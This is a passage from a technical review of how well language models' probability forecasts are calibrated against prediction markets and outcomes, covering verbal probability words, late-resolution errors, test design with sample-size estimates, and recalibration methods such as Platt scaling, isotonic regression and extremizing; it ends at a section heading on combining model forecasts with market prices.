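People's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to almost 96%. If both words contribute equally to the difference, a model might read "unlikely" as 20% where people read 15%, and "likely" as 75% where people read 70%. Raising both numbers mainly changes the intercept of the recalibration line, whereas the favorite-longshot bias changes the slope. The models' numbers exceeded people's by slightly more for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for their opposites, by about 2 percentage points, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

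Petridis and colleagues conclude that models share the structure of human usage but not its calibration. Here "calibration" means agreement with people's numbers, because the test involves no events to check forecasts against. The researchers suggest that models learned the ranking of the probability words from their training text, since models of all sizes and from all companies reproduce it. That is plausible, but they didn't examine the training text.

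In a related result reported by Petridis and colleagues, Belem and colleagues found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when they rate the statement it describes as true than when they rate it as false. People do this too, but much less. A model that read an expert's "likely" this way would exaggerate its existing estimate, pushing its forecast away from 50%.

Translating between words and numbers also adds noise. In another test, models chose a word for a number and later turned that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Four small models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Even a 5-point error is large relative to a longshot's probability, so a forecast converted to words and back can lose much of its precision.

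### Choices between gambles don't settle the question

*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted probability-weighting curves, like those used for racetrack bettors, to language models' choices in 56 gambling games. The curves were based on the guaranteed amount that a model treated as equal in value to each gamble. For possible losses, GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, gave too much weight to low probabilities and too little to high ones, as people do. For possible gains, however, the models were closer to rational than people are.

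*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of curve and describes models' decisions as unstable when the models lack knowledge about the probabilities. A curve estimated from one set of gambles may therefore not apply to another.

These games have a more basic limitation as evidence about forecasts. The model is given the probability and has to choose, whereas a forecaster has to estimate it. A model could overvalue a 5% chance of winning money and still correctly estimate that an event has a 5% chance of happening.

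### The effect of later training is still unclear

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a collection of text. Developers then adjust them in post-training, using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Nel suggests that raters prefer confident answers, and that this makes models overconfident. The idea is reasonable, but KalshiBench doesn't test it.

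Nel also blames the first stage because it doesn't penalize miscalibrated confidence. This is only partly right. The usual training objective does penalize miscalibrated probabilities for the next word. If 70% of the sentences that begin in a certain way continue with "yes", the model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 70%. But the objective doesn't require answers the model gives with the statement "I am 70% sure" to be right 70% of the time.

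Petridis and colleagues cite a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that the confidence language models express in words is less reliable than the confidence implied by their token probabilities, and more likely to be too high.

The forecasting studies above all used finished chat models, so their results could reflect the training text, post-training or both. They can't show how much of the error the models learned from human writing. To isolate the effect of post-training, a researcher would give a model the same questions before and after that stage.

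### The newest models in reasoning tests

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models from the second half of 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for known errors of human judgment. It did not test forecasts of real events, so it can only indicate whether newer models share the habits that could make people overrate longshots.

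One such habit is neglecting base rates, or how common something is to begin with. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of being ill, but people often give a much higher number. Jhang used problems like this because they have exact answers.

How a model was asked for estimates affected its errors. In one experiment, asking a model for several estimates with a weight for each raised its average error on these problems by 2.75 percentage points, compared with asking for the estimates alone. Using the weights to average the estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights had made the estimates themselves worse. Forecasting studies that ask for probabilities in different formats may therefore disagree even when they test the same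 model.

People also tend to overestimate how likely detailed stories are, and sometimes judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In a study by Imannezhad and colleagues, cited by Jhang, GPT-5 made this error too, but much less often than people did (in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% of theirs).

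## Do language models go wrong in the same way close to resolution?

No published study appears to have measured this directly. Language models fall behind the market as resolution approaches, and they often give lower probabilities than the market to events it prices as nearly certain. But most studies that follow models over time report accuracy or the size of each revision, neither of which shows whether the probabilities are too close to 50% or too extreme. A direct test is feasible, though it would need many more independent events in each subject than most existing studies have.

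### The market overtakes the models near the end

Some of the best evidence comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from Kalshi events. Their results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, 76% of them in sports. The benchmark schedules each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the event's close, so an event first forecast 16 days ahead is forecast again at eight, four, two and one days. Every model receives the contract's current prices and the same news articles, which GPT-4o collects.

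Far from resolution, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market. The models and the market both improved as resolution approached, but the market improved faster and was the most accurate near the end. Yang and colleagues attribute this to traders picking up breaking news faster than the models. In live sport, for example, traders can watch the game, while a model has only the articles in its prompt.

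That explanation is incomplete, because the benchmark seems to take the market's forecast from the same prices it shows the models. A model that repeated the price would have tied with the market, so near resolution the models must have moved away from a price that was more accurate than their own forecasts. Similarly, the models that beat the market long before resolution had improved on its price, which is easier than forecasting without it.

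A smaller experiment on 100 events shows how much the models relied on prices. They were most accurate with both prices and news, and least accurate with neither. With prices alone, they were only slightly less accurate on average than with both.

Yang and colleagues left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results, because accuracy at that point depends mostly on access to live information. This makes sense for ranking models, but it removes the period in which sports prices are most biased. In the main results, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, effectively a tie. GPT-5 was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.042 against the market's 0.069. These figures combine all horizons beyond three hours, so GPT-5's advantage in calibration may not have lasted into the final day.

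### How outdated news can look like underconfidence

Yang and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with market prices for contracts that eventually resolved yes. The models usually gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the market at prices of 50 to 60 cents, but it also avoided very high probabilities.

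This looks like the underconfidence of political traders on Kalshi, but a perfectly calibrated model would show the same pattern if it had less information than the market. Suppose 100 favorites each have an 80% chance of winning before their games start. Late in the games, market prices reflect the scores, while a model has only the pre-game news.

| Situation late in the game | Games | Market price | Model's forecast | Favorites that win |
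|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite is ahead | 75 | 96 cents | 80% | 72 |
| Favorite is behind | 25 | 32 cents | 80% | 8 |
| All games | 100 | 80 cents on average | 80% | 80 |

The model forecasts 80% for each of the 100 favorites, and it is calibrated because 80 of them win. But the average price among those 80 winners is about 90 cents, so the model would look underconfident to anyone who looked only at contracts that resolved yes. Among games priced at 96 cents, its forecast would look 16 points too low.

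Outdated news can also cause real underconfidence if a model mixes it with a current price. If the model averages its 80% with the market's price, it forecasts 88% for favorites priced at 96%, which win 96% of the time. It forecasts 56% for those that are behind, which win only 32% of the time. Something like this may have happened in Prophet Arena, where the models saw current prices next to articles that could be hours old. To find out, a researcher would have to check how often events happened at each stated probability, separately for each time before resolution.

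### Some models barely improve with later information

If models used new information well, their forecasts should improve as a question nears its end. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) found little improvement in two small open models. The benchmark replays resolved Polymarket questions using an archive of Reddit posts, and a model can read only posts written before a chosen date. As that date moved from 25% of the way through each market's life to 50%, 75% and 100%, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 63.4%, and its Brier score stayed near 0.21. Ministral-8B's results were essentially unchanged.

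This is weak evidence about the final days. The archive ended in January 2026, before many of the markets closed, so in the main tests half of the forecasts came at least 23 days before closing. The length of a market's life also depends on its actual end date, which was not always knowable in advance.

Nearly all of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would reach number one that week, and nearly all resolved no. Without Reddit posts, the models gave probabilities near the low overall frequency of yes and were usually right. When given the posts, they often took fans' excitement as evidence that a song would reach number one. This is one way ordinary human writing could lead a model to overrate longshots, even if it contains no market prices.

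Larger models did better in *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the news from late December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time and let models revise their forecasts on 330 questions whenever they chose. GPT 5.5 was the most accurate and improved throughout the simulation. On a few questions that Polymarket also covered, its forecasts sometimes moved before the market, as with the Super Bowl, and sometimes moved in the right direction but later than the market, as with who would become Nepal's prime minister.

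Some models didn't update their forecasts unless the prompt encouraged them to. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then just advanced the calendar. Human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project also left old forecasts unchanged, so outdated forecasts may make both groups look miscalibrated near a deadline.

Goel and colleagues describe GPT 5.5 as significantly overconfident because it gave a probability of at least 50% to 27.4% of its wrong final answers. But even a calibrated forecaster is wrong about a quarter of the time on answers it gives 75%, so this figure isn't evidence of overconfidence unless we also know how often GPT 5.5 was right at the same probabilities.

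### Overconfidence was smaller at shorter horizons in one comparison

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, compared two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. The usual way is to put everything into one prompt and ask for an answer. LEAP instead asks a model to judge each piece of evidence separately, then combines the judgments using Bayes' rule:

final probability ∝ starting probability × likelihood of each piece of evidence

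Suppose a bill starts with a 50% chance of passing, and an article reports news that is three times as likely to appear if the bill will pass. The odds go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a 75% chance. A second, independent article of the same strength raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second article merely repeats the first, the chance should stay at 75%. LEAP therefore groups articles that share a source and keeps one from each group. Without this step, its ECE rose from 0.088 to 0.158. Double counting could easily be worse near a deadline, when many outlets repeat the same announcement.

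Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on questions that resolved about 7, 30 or 60 days after the model collected its evidence. The single-prompt method was more overconfident at every horizon, by 13.3 percentage points at 7 days and 23.3 at 60 days.

These numbers are differences between two methods, so they don't show how overconfident either one was at each horizon. If LEAP's own error stayed about the same, the single-prompt forecasts became less overconfident closer to resolution. That would fit the idea that old information makes forecasts look overconfident, since less can change in a week than in two months. But each horizon contained different questions. The shortest horizon was also a week, so the results can't show whether the error disappears or reverses in the last day.

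### Do models change their forecasts enough after news?

A model could also be wrong near resolution because it reacts too little to decisive news, as basketball fans did in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested this with the EvolveCast benchmark, which has 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news articles. They asked small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, for a forecast before and after each article, and compared the change with how much the Metaculus crowd's forecast moved.

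Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models changed their forecasts much too little. Given the options up, down or no change, the best model matched the direction of the crowd's change only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked directly which way the forecast should move, one model's agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to 49%, but the larger models chose "no change" too often. The larger models did worse when given all earlier articles instead of just the latest one, partly because they started to predict increases when the crowd's forecast had not changed.

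The method probably exaggerates the problem. The models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of three percentage points, but any movement by the crowd counted as a change. A model that sensibly kept its rating after minor news would count as wrong. The main measure of the size of changes is also a squared error, which doesn't show whether a change was too small or too large.

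Yuan and colleagues also gave the models the crowd's forecast, and it didn't help. But prices clearly helped the larger models in Prophet Arena. More capable models may therefore be much better at copying a published probability, and results from small models are a poor guide to this ability.

### Why the size of an update is a poor measure

In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) explain why comparing models by how much they update can be misleading. They gave seven models four levels of information, from no background to several facts and an analysis, on 40 resolved questions from Manifold, a forecasting site. They then measured how much the probability of the correct outcome rose per level. This "update slope" is unrelated to the recalibration slope.

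A model that starts near the right answer has little room to move. If its probability of the correct outcome never falls, the update slope can be at most:

0.4 × (1 − starting probability of the correct outcome)

A model that starts at 50% can have an update slope of up to 0.20, while one that starts at 90% can't exceed 0.04, even if it uses evidence just as well.

The scale used to measure updates matters a great deal close to resolution, when many forecasts are already near 0% or 100%. Going from 96% to 99% is a change of only three percentage points, but on the logit scale it is about as large as going from 50% to 80%. Measuring updates in percentage points could therefore make models seem to stop reacting near the deadline when they are reacting correctly.

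The other problem is how researchers prepare the evidence. In an earlier version of the experiment, the language model that wrote the background had access to each question's outcome, with instructions not to reveal it. With this background, the tested models' average probability of the correct outcome rose from 52% to 69%. When the writing model didn't have the outcome, the average rose to only 57%. A check found explicit hints in just 1.67% of cases, so either the informed model influenced the result mostly through its choice and emphasis of facts, or the uninformed model produced weaker evidence.

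EvolveCast is less exposed to this problem because it used real articles and compared models with the crowd instead of the outcome. Hindcast may be more exposed because it selected questions partly by how well earlier Reddit posts supported the correct answer, which would make the posts look more useful than they usually are.

### Confidence in unfinished work

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question, whether a model can judge its own chance of success while it works on a task. Five open models searched the web to answer difficult questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but they eventually succeeded only 31% of the time. By the last step, average confidence fell to 65% and the calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.342.

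At both points, the calibration error equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the models were overconfident at practically every confidence level. They were still very overconfident when they finished.

However, their confidence separated successes from failures much better by the last step. Halfway through, a randomly chosen successful attempt had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one at most about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. At the last step, the figure was 85%. From the first 70% of an attempt to its last step, confidence rose by an average of 15 points in successful attempts and fell by 6 in failed ones.

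The reason seems to be that the models often gave up on one line of search and tried another. High confidence halfway through may have reflected a promising lead that the model later dropped, rather than its chance of finishing the task correctly. Confidence partway through was more informative on coding tasks, where early actions are harder to undo.

This case differs from forecasting because the model's own actions affect the outcome, and because "halfway" depends on how many steps the model eventually took, which it couldn't know at the time. Still, it shows that a model's confidence can become more informative near the end and remain badly calibrated. The overconfidence is also the opposite of the caution that Yang and colleagues describe, so a model's probabilities may not all go wrong in the same way close to resolution.

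### A direct test at fixed times

No study appears to have fitted a recalibration slope to language models' forecasts by time to resolution. To do so, a researcher should ask the models the same questions several times before a scheduled deadline, for example 30 days, seven days, one day, three hours and ten minutes ahead. Questions that settle early would drop out of later rounds, and the researcher would score the rest only after every deadline had passed. This design avoids sorting forecasts by the actual end time, which can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated.

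For live sport, the game clock is a better choice. *The Blown Lead Paradox* (2026) evaluates published win probabilities at 20 fixed points in each game, from the start to 95% of the way through normal playing time. Each game counts once at each point, however often its probabilities were updated. The clearest errors appeared late in games, at probabilities near 0% and 100%.

The World Cup study by Schröder and colleagues comes closest to testing language models near resolution, but all of its forecasts were made before kickoff, when little new information arrives. For example, *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* finds that the Brier score of NBA prices improved only from 0.204 to 0.199 over the last day before the game. A test of errors close to resolution has to keep collecting forecasts during play.

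### Showing and hiding prices

At each fixed time, the researcher would give the model news and prices, news only, prices only, or neither. The news-only condition must leave out any article that mentions odds, prices or market forecasts.

A fifth version would show a false price. If the true price is 70 cents, each prompt would show either 60 or 80 cents, chosen at random. If forecasts are 15 points higher on average with the 80-cent price, three-quarters of the price difference is carrying over into the model's forecasts. This measures copying much more directly than a correlation between forecasts and prices, which can also arise because both reflect the same news.

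Another useful check is whether combining the model's forecasts with market prices improves on the prices alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) does this by fitting a weighted average of a forecasting system's probabilities and market prices to the outcomes. On one set of heavily traded markets, the best average gave the system about a third of the weight, even though prices alone were more accurate than the system alone. On another set of questions, the prices added nothing to the system's forecasts. A weight near zero for the model would be consistent with copying the price, but it could also mean that the model's independent forecasts were poor.

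The news given to the model also needs a fixed cutoff. Hindcast's archive is a useful template because every search returns only documents from before the chosen time. Whoever selects or summarizes the articles shouldn't know the outcome. The researcher should compare the model with the price at the news cutoff as well as the latest price. If the articles stop at noon and the price is from 3 p.m., the market has the advantage of three more hours of information, which is unrelated to judgment.

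The next step is to fit the recalibration line separately for each subject and time, once for the model and once for the market, using the same questions for both. Le's slopes for Kalshi show which subjects to include. Politics and weather are the most useful pair because their late errors go in opposite directions. Le's slopes shouldn't be the benchmark, since a new set of contracts could easily have different ones.

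### Games with known probabilities

We can calculate the true probabilities in a simulated game, unlike those of real events. In a simple game, each play gives one point to either team with equal chance, and one team leads by two points. The leading team's exact chance of winning can be calculated from the number of plays left.

| Plays left | Leading team's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 9 | 74.6% |
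| 5 | 81.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% |

A model that overrates late comebacks would underestimate the leader's chance of winning, and the error would grow as the game neared its end. Current models could calculate these probabilities exactly, so a test should use more complicated rules, or hide the rules and let the model learn from past games. The test could present the same positions both as plain numbers and as match commentary. If the error appeared only with commentary, stories about comebacks would be a more likely cause than bad arithmetic.

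Win probabilities calculated for real matches can be miscalibrated themselves, so they are a poor standard for judging a language model's forecasts. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (2026) examines a statistical model of cricket matches in which a team is chasing a target. When the chasing team needed six to eight runs per over (a set of six balls), the model gave it a 78.5% chance of winning on average, but the team won 75.3% of the time. A language model that gave the correct 75.3% would look underconfident compared with the statistical model's 78.5%.

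There is some evidence that language models can make humanlike errors in simulated tasks. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B repeated an experiment in which people had seen 40 past values of a random series and predicted later ones. Like the people, Qwen overreacted to recent values, most strongly when the series tended to return quickly to its average. It had no market price to copy, which supports the idea that models can share human errors without a market. But Qwen predicted numbers rather than probabilities, and the similarity doesn't prove that it learned these errors from human text.

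The researcher could also test the model on a question where no news arrives, such as the earlier example of a minister with a constant daily risk of resigning. This would show whether the model lowers its forecast fast enough as the deadline approaches.

### Random variation can imitate overreaction

The same forecasts would show whether a model's revisions are predictable. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a simple check for this, using questions from Metaculus and Polymarket among others:

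change in forecast = intercept + slope × earlier forecast

A rational forecaster would have a slope of zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall, so the model is becoming entrenched in its initial forecast. A negative slope means that high forecasts tend to come back down, which suggests overreaction.

Language models complicate this because they may give different numbers when asked the same question twice. Suppose a model's typical answer is 60%, but it writes 66% the first time and 60% the second. The fall looks like a correction of an overreaction, although nothing has changed. As *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out, this noise can make a rational agent appear to overreact, both in this check and in Augenblick and colleagues' comparison of movement with uncertainty.

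A practical solution is to ask the model each question several times, then use one set of answers as the earlier forecast and a separate set to calculate the change. This keeps the same random error from appearing on both sides of the equation.

### How many events would the test need?

Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a recalibration slope that differs from 1, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of events needed is roughly:

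n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / ((b − 1)² × I)

Here b is the true slope, and I is the average of q(1 − q) × logit(p)², where p is the stated probability and q is the true frequency at that probability. The quantity I measures how much information each forecast provides about the slope, on average. A forecast of 50% provides none, because its logit is zero.

If the forecasts are spread equally over 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the intercept is zero, and the events are independent, then I is about 0.176 for a slope of 1.2. The test therefore needs about 7.84 / (0.04 × 0.176), or 1,100 events. The next table repeats the calculation for other slopes.

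| True slope | Events needed |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14,400 |
| 1.10 | 3,900 |
| 1.20 | 1,100 |
| 1.34 | 470 |

The first and last rows correspond to Le's estimates for political contracts in the last hour, with and without an allowance for noise. If the smaller estimate is right, a test of only a few hundred political events will almost certainly miss the miscalibration.

Existing studies are too small to answer this question. With the same spread of forecasts and one yes-or-no question per match, the 104 World Cup matches would give a margin of error of about ±0.4 around a slope of 1. Prophet Arena has enough events overall, but only 7% of them (about 96) are about politics, so the margin for politics would be about the same. Asking more models, or asking the same model more often, wouldn't add events.

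The sample must be larger if events are linked. If events come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the sample must be 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, times as large, which raises the 1,100 events to about 2,400. Detecting a change of 0.2 between two times takes up to twice the original 1,100 events, but fewer if using the same questions makes the estimates at the two times correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, about 1,100 events would be enough.

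With four subjects, 1,100 independent events per subject, five fixed times and the four main versions of the prompt, each model would make 88,000 forecasts. An automated study could easily collect that many, but finding 1,100 independent political events with scheduled deadlines would probably be harder. The simulated games need far fewer cases because the researcher can compare each forecast with the exact probability instead of with a win or a loss.

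### What the results would mean

| Evidence | Copied prices | Inherited beliefs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding prices | The error mostly disappears | The error remains | The error follows the age of the news or the wording of the prompt |
| Showing a false price | Forecasts move strongly towards it | Forecasts move little | Forecasts move little |
| Slopes by subject | They match the market's, including opposite errors in politics and weather | They depend on the type of situation, such as a late comeback | They show no stable link to either |
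| Simulated games | Little or no error | The same errors as people, especially in commentary | No error, or errors unlike people's |

No single row is conclusive. A model might sensibly follow a false price because prices are usually informative, so we can conclude that it inherits the market's bias only if it both copies prices strongly and makes the same errors as the market. Hiding prices can't remove what a model learned from old odds in its training data, so the simulated games are the best check on inherited beliefs, provided that people answer the same questions and make the same mistakes.

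The same model might copy political prices that are too close to 50%, overrate comebacks in sport, and become overconfident whenever its news is out of date. Its average slope across all subjects could then be close to 1, as the average for Kalshi prices was, even though most of its individual forecasts needed correcting.

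## How can the errors be corrected?

If a model's 80% forecasts keep coming true 87% of the time, a simple formula can correct them. It is harder to find a correction that still works on next month's questions, or on the last day before a deadline. A fixed formula that improved one forecasting system made another worse. Formulas also can't make up for news that wasn't available to the model.

### Three ways to adjust a probability

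Platt scaling fits the recalibration line to past forecasts with known outcomes, then applies its intercept and slope to each new forecast:

logit(corrected probability) = a + b × logit(stated probability)

Suppose a is 0, b is √3 (about 1.73) and the model's forecast is 0.90. The logit of 0.90 is 2.197. Multiplying by √3 gives 3.806, which converts back to a probability of 0.978. This raises the odds from 9:1 to about 45:1. A forecast of 0.50 does not change, because its logit is 0.

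Log-odds extremizing averages the logits of several forecasts of the same event and multiplies the result by a number d, usually above 1. Forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% have an average logit of 0.880, which corresponds to a probability of 71%, and a d of √3 raises this to 82%. *AIA Forecaster* shows that extremizing is the same as averaging the logits and then applying Platt scaling with a slope of d and no intercept.

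Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises, not that the relationship is a straight line. If past forecasts break this rule, the method merges neighboring groups of forecasts until the rule holds.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 65% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 65% |
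| 80% | 20 | 17 (85%) | 85% |

Isotonic regression's flexibility helps when the calibration curve has an odd shape, but with little data the method fits chance patterns. If a model's ten highest forecasts all came true, it would turn them into 100%. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026), which tests these corrections on forecasts about the Nasdaq-100 share index, therefore limits the output for one of its models to between 1% and 99%. It also requires 26 known outcomes before applying either method to that model, and 104 for the other model. Until then, it can use a simpler correction that shifts every logit by the same amount so that the average forecast matches the historical frequency.

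### What a slope of √3 gains and loses

When an event has a true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The table applies this to a forecast of 0.90 before and after the correction.

| True frequency | Score at 0.90 | Score at 0.978 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.978 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.096 |

The possible gain and loss are both about 0.006, so the correction breaks even when events happen at a rate halfway between the original and corrected forecasts. For events that the model puts at 90%, it helps only if they happen more than 93.9% of the time, which means the forecasts need a recalibration slope above about 1.24. For forecasts of 70%, the slope they need has to be above about 1.34. Applying a slope of √3 can therefore do harm even when the forecasts are too close to 50%.

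Close to resolution, many forecasts are near 0 or 100%, where an error in the probability barely changes the Brier score. A slope of √3 turns 99% into 99.97%, which cuts the chance of a surprise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,900. If 99% was right, the expected Brier score worsens by less than 0.0001, but anyone who uses the new number to bet or buy insurance could lose a lot.

### The same slope helped one system and hurt another

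The system in *AIA Forecaster*, built by researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater, had OpenAI's o3 search the news and forecast each question ten times. The researchers tested several corrections to the average forecast on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets.

| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling, slope fixed at √3 | 0.1076 |
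| Platt scaling, fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to a different benchmark | 0.1134 |

The value √3 came from work by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts, not from data on language models. In hindsight, the best slope for this system was 2.27. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%.

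The researchers conclude that language models hedge towards 50%, probably because of training on human ratings, and that changing the prompt does little to stop it. In their more convincing example, o3 lowered its forecast that a 50-meter freestyle record would survive another month from 98% to 97%, explicitly as a hedge. The other example is much weaker. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, when such indexes had risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but one outcome doesn't show that the forecast was too low.

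*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tried the same slope on a different forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search. (Alur also worked on the Bridgewater system, but this is not the Yuan who led the EvolveCast study.) On 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, the correction worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The most likely explanation is that the second test corrected single forecasts instead of averages. The paper describes the input as a single run in one place and as an average in another. But the uncorrected score was 0.1517, the same as for a single run, while the average of ten runs scored 0.1417.

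Suppose 81% of the events in some set happen, and each run of a model is equally likely to give a forecast of 50% or 90%. The average forecast is 70%, and multiplying its log odds by √3 correctly raises it to 81%. But a single run's forecast of 90% is already overconfident, and the same correction raises it to 97.8%.

| Forecast | Excess Brier score before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
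| Average of many runs | 0.012 | almost 0 |
| Single run | 0.052 | 0.062 |

A model whose individual forecasts look overconfident can look underconfident when we average them, much as a crowd's average forecast is too cautious even when its members' forecasts aren't.

This explanation isn't proven, because the model, the search tool and the questions also changed. The prompt for GPT-5.1 warned that scoring penalizes overconfidence, but such a warning should encourage hedging and make the correction more useful. Applying √3 to the average of GPT-5.1's ten runs would resolve much of the uncertainty. But a worse score wouldn't prove that the forecasts needed no correction, because √3 would also worsen the score if the right slope were 1.2.

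### Offsets by source, slopes by subject

A single formula assumes that the error is the same for every kind of question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, adds a separate offset for each source of questions:

logit(corrected probability) = a + b × logit(stated probability) + offset for the source

The fitting method penalizes large offsets, so a source with little data stays close to the common line. Murphy reports that the forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. All the DBnomics questions in this benchmark are about temperatures at French weather stations, so the result doesn't show a difference between markets and economic series. Murphy's main system forecasts these temperatures by counting how often past temperatures at that time of year exceeded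 the threshold, without using a language model. The underconfidence therefore probably reflects that method more than it reflects language models.

An offset also can't correct underconfidence if that means probabilities too close to 50%. An offset of −0.3 lowers 20% to 16% and 80% to 75%, so it moves the first forecast away from 50% and the second towards it. Pulling forecasts towards 50% in one source and away from it in another would take a separate slope for each source. But "overconfident" and "underconfident" may mean here only that the probabilities were too high for the Polymarket questions, about 11% of which resolved yes, and too low for the temperature questions, 88% of which did.

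Calibration brought no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model. In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.5 points to Murphy's 100-point accuracy index and source offsets added 1.8. Those gains shrank to 0.7 and 1.0 when the model received the crowd's forecast.

The choice of questions could also distort a fitted intercept. Murphy kept only questions that had resolved by April 2026, which left about 100 of the roughly 250 market questions in each round. Questions that resolve early often resolve as yes, so a correction fitted to such a sample can raise probabilities too much.

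For late forecasts, the natural next step is to fit a separate slope for each subject and time to resolution, but few people have enough data to do so. A sensible compromise is to move the slope for each group of questions towards the overall slope. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) does this for a related problem, giving a group with n past questions a weight of n / (n + 50) on its own estimate. With this weighting, a slope of 1.5 fitted to 50 political questions and an overall slope of 1.0 would combine to 1.25.

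Le's market slopes can't fill the gap, because they describe traders' errors. More flexible curves don't guarantee an improvement. For example, the spline that Qiu and Qiu fitted to temperature markets brought no significant gain.

### A calibrator that reads the question

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), the correction depends on the text of the question. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and returns a range of possible probabilities, built from Beta distributions. A Beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). Parameters of 3 and 2 give a mean of 60%, as do 30 and 20, but the second curve is much narrower. The mean of the calibrator's output is the corrected forecast, and the spread shows how uncertain the calibrator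 is.

The calibrator can't learn from yes-or-no outcomes how wide the curve should be, because a wide curve and a narrow one with the same mean get the same score whatever happens. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts for Metaculus and the spread of prices over the market's life for Polymarket. The spread of prices is a questionable substitute for disagreement among forecasters, because it is wide whenever decisive news moves a price from 20 to 90 cents, even if traders agreed throughout.

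The next table compares the corrections on 1,614 later questions from those two platforms and on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which was not used in training.

| Correction | Claude Sonnet 4, Metaculus and Polymarket: Brier score | ECE | Qwen3-32B, Kalshi: Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
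| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

On the familiar platforms, the simple corrections produced most of the improvement. Human forecasts helped only slightly, as the calibrator scored 0.128 without them. On Kalshi, the simple corrections made the forecasts worse, while the calibrator still improved them. Claude's uncorrected forecasts on Kalshi were overconfident, so they needed to be made less extreme, which is the opposite of what a √3 correction does.

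The comparison is unfair to Platt scaling, because Dai and colleagues apply the formula to the probability instead of its logit. To leave forecasts of 50% and 90% unchanged, their version would have to turn 99% into 94%. That is especially damaging close to resolution, when many forecasts should be near 0 or 100%. But it can't fully explain why Platt scaling failed on Kalshi, since isotonic regression failed there too. Dai and colleagues also left out sports, weather and cryptocurrency, so nobody knows whether the calibrator would correct the late errors in sports and weather markets.

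Yuan and colleagues also went beyond a fixed formula by training a model to revise forecasts of related events together, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%, where the second can't be more likely than the first. When the model was given the reasoning behind each forecast, its revisions lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375. Without the reasoning, they lowered it only to 0.1476. But simply averaging ten runs achieved 0.1417, and the difference between that and the full method could be due to chance.

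### Combining a model with a market price

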